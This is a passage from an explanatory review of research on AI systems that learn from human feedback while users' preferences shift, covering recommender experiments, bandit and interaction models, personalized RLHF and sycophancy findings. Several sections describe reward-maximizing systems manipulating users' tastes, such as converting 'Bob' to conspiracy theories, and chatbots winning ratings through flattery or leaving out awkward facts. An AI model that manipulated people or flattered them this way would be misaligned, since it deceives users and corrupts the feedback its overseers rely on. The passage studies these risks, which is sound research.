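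Experiments with short videos have not found that people avoid repetition. Kim and Lee (2026), in *WatchLens*, had 30 students use a TikTok-like site for at least 20 minutes a day. For two days, the suggestions beside each video came from the same category, and for another two days they came equally from all five categories. The typical student watched for 1,079 seconds per session with same-category suggestions, compared with 700 seconds with varied ones. But watching longer does not necessarily mean enjoying the videos more, and the students had chosen the video that determined the category. They could also return to a varied feed when they tired of that category.

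Another study, *SILC* (2026), which is about loading videos in advance, changed the order of videos in people's own TikTok feeds. It reports that participants' engagement ratings were similar with and without the reordering. The study rearranged videos only within the lists that TikTok had already selected, so this is a much weaker change than the one from rotation to blocks.

A recommendation made before an item starts can also affect how much people enjoy it. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which a music system told listeners that they would like or dislike the next excerpt. The predictions changed their ratings of songs they already knew they liked or disliked, and predictions of dislike had more effect when listeners trusted the system.

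On real platforms, behaviour can change because the algorithm has changed. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that reminded users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo attributes this to the recommender, which learned from responses to the campaign that users already strongly liked the promoted content, and then showed them more of it. A researcher who saw only the usage records might have concluded that the users' tastes had changed.

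Asking people directly avoids that mistake, but the timing of the questions matters. In a 2025 experiment reported in *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner asked 166 people which news topics they liked, asked again 48 hours later, and found no significant change. They asked the second time before showing people feeds that were either close to or far from their earlier choices. The result suggests that stated preferences are fairly stable over two days, but it doesn't test whether the feeds changed them.

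The largest of these experiments with direct questions concerns political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off did not move opinions back.

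That asymmetry looks unlike satiation, which fades when the exposure stops. But for many users the exposure may have continued. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed after the algorithm was turned off.

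## Why do changing preferences matter for systems that optimize human feedback?

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions to the systems' output. A recommender learns from ratings and clicks, and a chatbot from people's choices between answers. If earlier output has changed a person's preferences, their rating reflects both the item and what they saw before it. A system that ignores this history may treat a song as disliked when the listener is only tired of it.

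With satiation, a system can correct this mistake by tracking what it has played. The problem is harder if exposure changes what people want, because a system can then raise its ratings by changing its users' preferences.

### Formal interaction models

Liu and three co-authors have proposed a general way to describe this kind of feedback. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, argue that designers should write down a formal interaction model, a mathematical description of how an AI system changes its users' internal state and how their behaviour changes the system. Two equations describe each user:

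x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the user's internal state, u is what the system shows them, w stands for outside influences, and y is the behaviour the system can observe, such as a click. The system also has its own state and two equations, and it takes the user's behaviour as input, so the user and the system form a loop.

In one of their examples, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the latest video. Watch time is the video's quality multiplied by the attention span. If every video has a quality of 1, the attention span settles at 2, and each video then gets 2 units of watch time. After one video of quality 0, the attention span drops to 1, and the next video of quality 1 gets 1 unit instead of 2.

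The rebounding bandit fits this form. The state x lists the user's satiation with each arm, u is the recommended arm, f is the satiation equation, and g gives that arm's reward, b − λx. An ordinary bandit isn't a formal interaction model, because only the recommender's estimates change, not the user.

Dean and colleagues see four uses for such models. Engineers can build them into simulators for training and testing. Researchers can fit them to real data to monitor how strongly a system affects people, or to discover that an assumption is wrong, as happened with fixed preferences in the comics experiment. The models can also help people anticipate the effects of a new algorithm, and control those effects through better objectives, interface design or public policy. Dean and colleagues surveyed recommender research and found plenty of work on anticipating and controlling effects but little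 on the first two uses. The rebounding bandit is typical, since its main product is an algorithm.

This research programme follows a guideline from Liu's dissertation, which is to decide which people and which of their characteristics matter, model those characteristics reliably, and then design the learning algorithm around the model. Liu says the guideline could also be applied to fine-tuning large language models. Liu also concedes that simplified models of users are good at exposing algorithmic difficulties but may offer little practical insight.

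Dean and colleagues make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, can unintentionally manipulate viewers' preferences. They cite *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a 2022 paper led by Micah Carroll, in which users' preferences can drift towards the content they expect the system to offer.

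### When the taste itself changes

Satiation alone gives no reason to fear manipulation. In a rebounding bandit, the system stops playing a song for a while because the listener will enjoy it more later. Each song's base reward is fixed, so the system can limit satiation but can't make listeners easier to please than they were at the start.

If exposure to content can change a user's tastes, the system can raise its reward either by finding content that suits the user or by shifting the user's tastes towards content that is easy to supply. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this possibility by letting the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions.

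Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he rates it −100, but he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one +100. His ratings total 0 after two such recommendations and 100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would have wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

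Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about a person with two possible cognitive states. Suppose the system can irreversibly switch the person from the first state to the second, and the switch makes a higher long-run average reward possible. If the planning horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes the sum of the person's ratings will cause the switch. Planning ahead therefore gives the system an incentive to manipulate the person here, although it helps the user of a rebounding bandit.

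Short horizons are also risky. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step will recommend it, while a longer horizon may prevent this. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

A designer can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a user is satiated or has changed values, because the state x can include either. A tired listener and a rested one can agree that the song is better after a break, but Bob before his change and Bob after it disagree about what the system should have done. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's story can be retold with the same mathematical structure so that the influence seems welcome. Whether a change is legitimate therefore depends on facts and values that aren't in the equations.

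These examples show that the failure is possible, but they don't show how often it happens. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in the examples, assumed that the system knows how people change, and left tests with real human data to future work. In practice, a recommender would have to learn from noisy data how to change people in ways that increase its reward.

### Which preferences should count?

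If a user's preferences change, someone has to decide which preferences the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores any objections they had before the system influenced them |
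| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock them into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them improve on that development |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step at a time | Can still favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
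| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach, each of which must prefer the system to inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

One reply to the worry is to take the user's history into account. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) does this for chatbots, training them on real conversations with each user's long-term history as an input. This can keep a system from treating a tired user as an uninterested one. But Carroll and colleagues argue that adding the person's cognitive state to the system's inputs doesn't settle which preferences it should serve. A system that can predict how Bob's preferences change is also better able to influence them.

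Another reply is to penalize the system for shifting preferences, as the title of the 2022 paper suggests. This requires an estimate of how people's preferences would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe directly. The penalty also treats good influence like bad, although people use educational software and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change.

Designers can also measure satisfaction differently. Dean and colleagues point to research at Twitter on measuring how much users value content instead of how much they engage with it. Asking people afterwards, as the comics experiment did, might catch regrets that ratings in the moment miss. But by then the system has already influenced the person answering. In Bob's case the final-reward objective is worse than adding up his ratings, because it favours converting him even if the system acts only once.

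Auditors can look for a system's influence on its users without first choosing an objective. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, including Liu, 2024) proposes measures of users' agency that account for how recommendations develop over time. Auditors could use such measures to show that a system leaves its users little control, but not to determine which of their preferences it ought to serve.

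### Users who leave

A system can change the feedback it receives without changing anyone's taste, because dissatisfied users may stop giving any. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which Liu also co-authored, models this. Each user belongs to one of several types, and the system can infer a user's type only from their clicks. A user who doesn't click may leave for good, with a probability that depends on their type and the recommendation.

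When users can leave, the best recommendation is not always the one they are most likely to click. Suppose all users are of one type. They click item A 60 per cent of the time and leave after half of the recommendations they don't click. They click item B only 50 per cent of the time but leave after a fifth of those they don't click. Showing only item A until a user leaves gets an average of 0.6/(0.4 × 0.5) = 3 clicks, while showing only item B gets 0.5/(0.5 × 0.2) = 5.

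Users who leave also distort the data. If half of an audience clicks on an item 90 per cent of the time, the other half clicks 30 per cent of the time, and everyone who doesn't click leaves, then 60 per cent of the audience clicks on the first showing. Three-quarters of those who remain are from the half that clicks more often, so 75 per cent of them click on the second showing. An analyst who looked only at the click rate might conclude that exposure had made people like the item more.

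Ben-Porat and colleagues show that an existing algorithm based on upper confidence bounds is optimal when all users are of one type. For two types, they give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of users. The model lets users leave but keeps their types fixed, so it doesn't represent satiation or changing tastes.

### Language models and personalized feedback

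Most chatbots learn from a more limited kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score, r, such that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A response that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 per cent of their comparisons. Training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A variant called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

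Carroll and colleagues suggest that RLHF resembles their final-reward objective, because people judge a response after reading it. A model can then get a higher reward by persuading the judge, such as by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. This danger is narrower than Bob's conversion, because the influence can take place within a single response and the people who compare responses are often not the people who later use the system.

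Standard RLHF also assumes that everyone has the same preferences. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that the reward model then amounts to a majority vote. If 70 per cent of people prefer the longer of two summaries, the reward model predicts a 70 per cent chance that any given person will. The team, which includes Liu and Lipton, proposes training a small user model together with the language model.

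The user model turns information about a person into an embedding, a list of numbers that the system places in front of the prompt. One part of the embedding comes from text, such as the person's description of what they like, and the other comes from an identifier and captures preferences that show up only in the person's choices. In the simplest version, this second part is a component shared by everyone plus a personal offset. Another version treats each person as a mixture of a few typical users, which takes less memory. New users get only the shared component until the system learns more about them. The training objective, personalized DPO (P-DPO), combines a term for each person's own preferences with a term for the shared ones.

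In a first test, Li and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts and assigned artificial preferences to ten workers. Seven always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. The personalized model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing at all for the three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because an empty summary is the shortest possible and the model produced it even though the training data contained none. But someone who likes short summaries presumably still wants a summary, so the result also shows how far optimization can go beyond the choices in the training data.

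They also used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The personalized models beat ordinary DPO in 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons. This test covered only 76 responses for 20 people, counted ties as wins for both sides, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to play the users and judge the responses.

The user model captures differences between people but has no variable for time. Suppose someone chooses long answers in 70 comparisons, then changes their mind and chooses short ones in the next 30. If the comparisons are otherwise alike, the model will learn a 70 per cent preference for long answers, which amounts to a majority vote between the person's past and present preferences. The system can still adapt if the person rewrites their description, the current conversation reveals what they want, or the developer retrains the model. But the user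 model does not represent the possibility that earlier answers caused the change, so it is not a formal interaction model.

Later methods could track a user's changing preferences with less feedback. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) describe each person's reward function as a weighted sum of a few basic ones and estimate the weights from ten of that person's responses. In human evaluations, their personalized answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67 per cent of the time. A developer could presumably ask for ten new responses whenever a user's preferences seemed to have changed, though this would not reveal why.

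Liu's HUMAIN Lab is pursuing both personalized RLHF, which its website lists under human-centred machine learning, and formal interaction models, which it lists under the societal and economic effects of large systems. Dean and colleagues expect interaction models to eventually cover language models as well.

### Evidence from language models

*PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalized training by bringing back 530 people from the PRISM study two years later to judge models trained with P-DPO on the earlier data. The fine-tuned models beat both the original model and one that received the personal information in its prompt. At least some of what people want from a chatbot therefore seems to last for years. But individual data added only a small gain, so these lasting preferences may be mostly ones that people share.

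Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy) and to act like companions (relationship-seeking). Participants again rewarded both traits when they compared answers, so another round of training on those choices would probably strengthen them. A stable liking for flattery is enough to drive this loop, even if no one's preferences change. It becomes the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe only if the flattery also changes the person who gives the feedback.

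There is some evidence that AI responses change the people who receive them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) cites findings that sycophantic answers lead people to judge their own behaviour as more moral and make them less willing to repair conflicts. *PRISM-X* cites research in which repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI could create emotional attachment and shift people's views on AI consciousness, though its own experiment didn't measure such effects. These findings also don't show that training favours sycophancy because of how sycophancy changes people, which would be the closest parallel to Bob.

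It is also uncertain how much of the sycophancy comes from human feedback. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the signals in preference data are mixed and largely appropriate, and traces the pressure towards sycophancy during training to the judge's instructions. It also cites a study of four datasets in which the preferred responses were only slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

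Personalization after training may also matter. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people talked to a chatbot over two weeks, while researchers looked for excessive agreement and mirroring of the user's values and political views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites another finding that models agree more when they have context from earlier interactions or a stored profile of the user. The user history that helps a system interpret feedback under satiation can therefore also make it more sycophantic.

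Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in studies of these loops. In *PRISM-X*, they were more sycophantic and relationship-seeking than the real participants, they varied less from one another, and their feedback developed differently over a conversation. Liu had warned in a 2023 dissertation that researchers have no clear way to verify how closely a language model's responses match those of the people it is meant to simulate.
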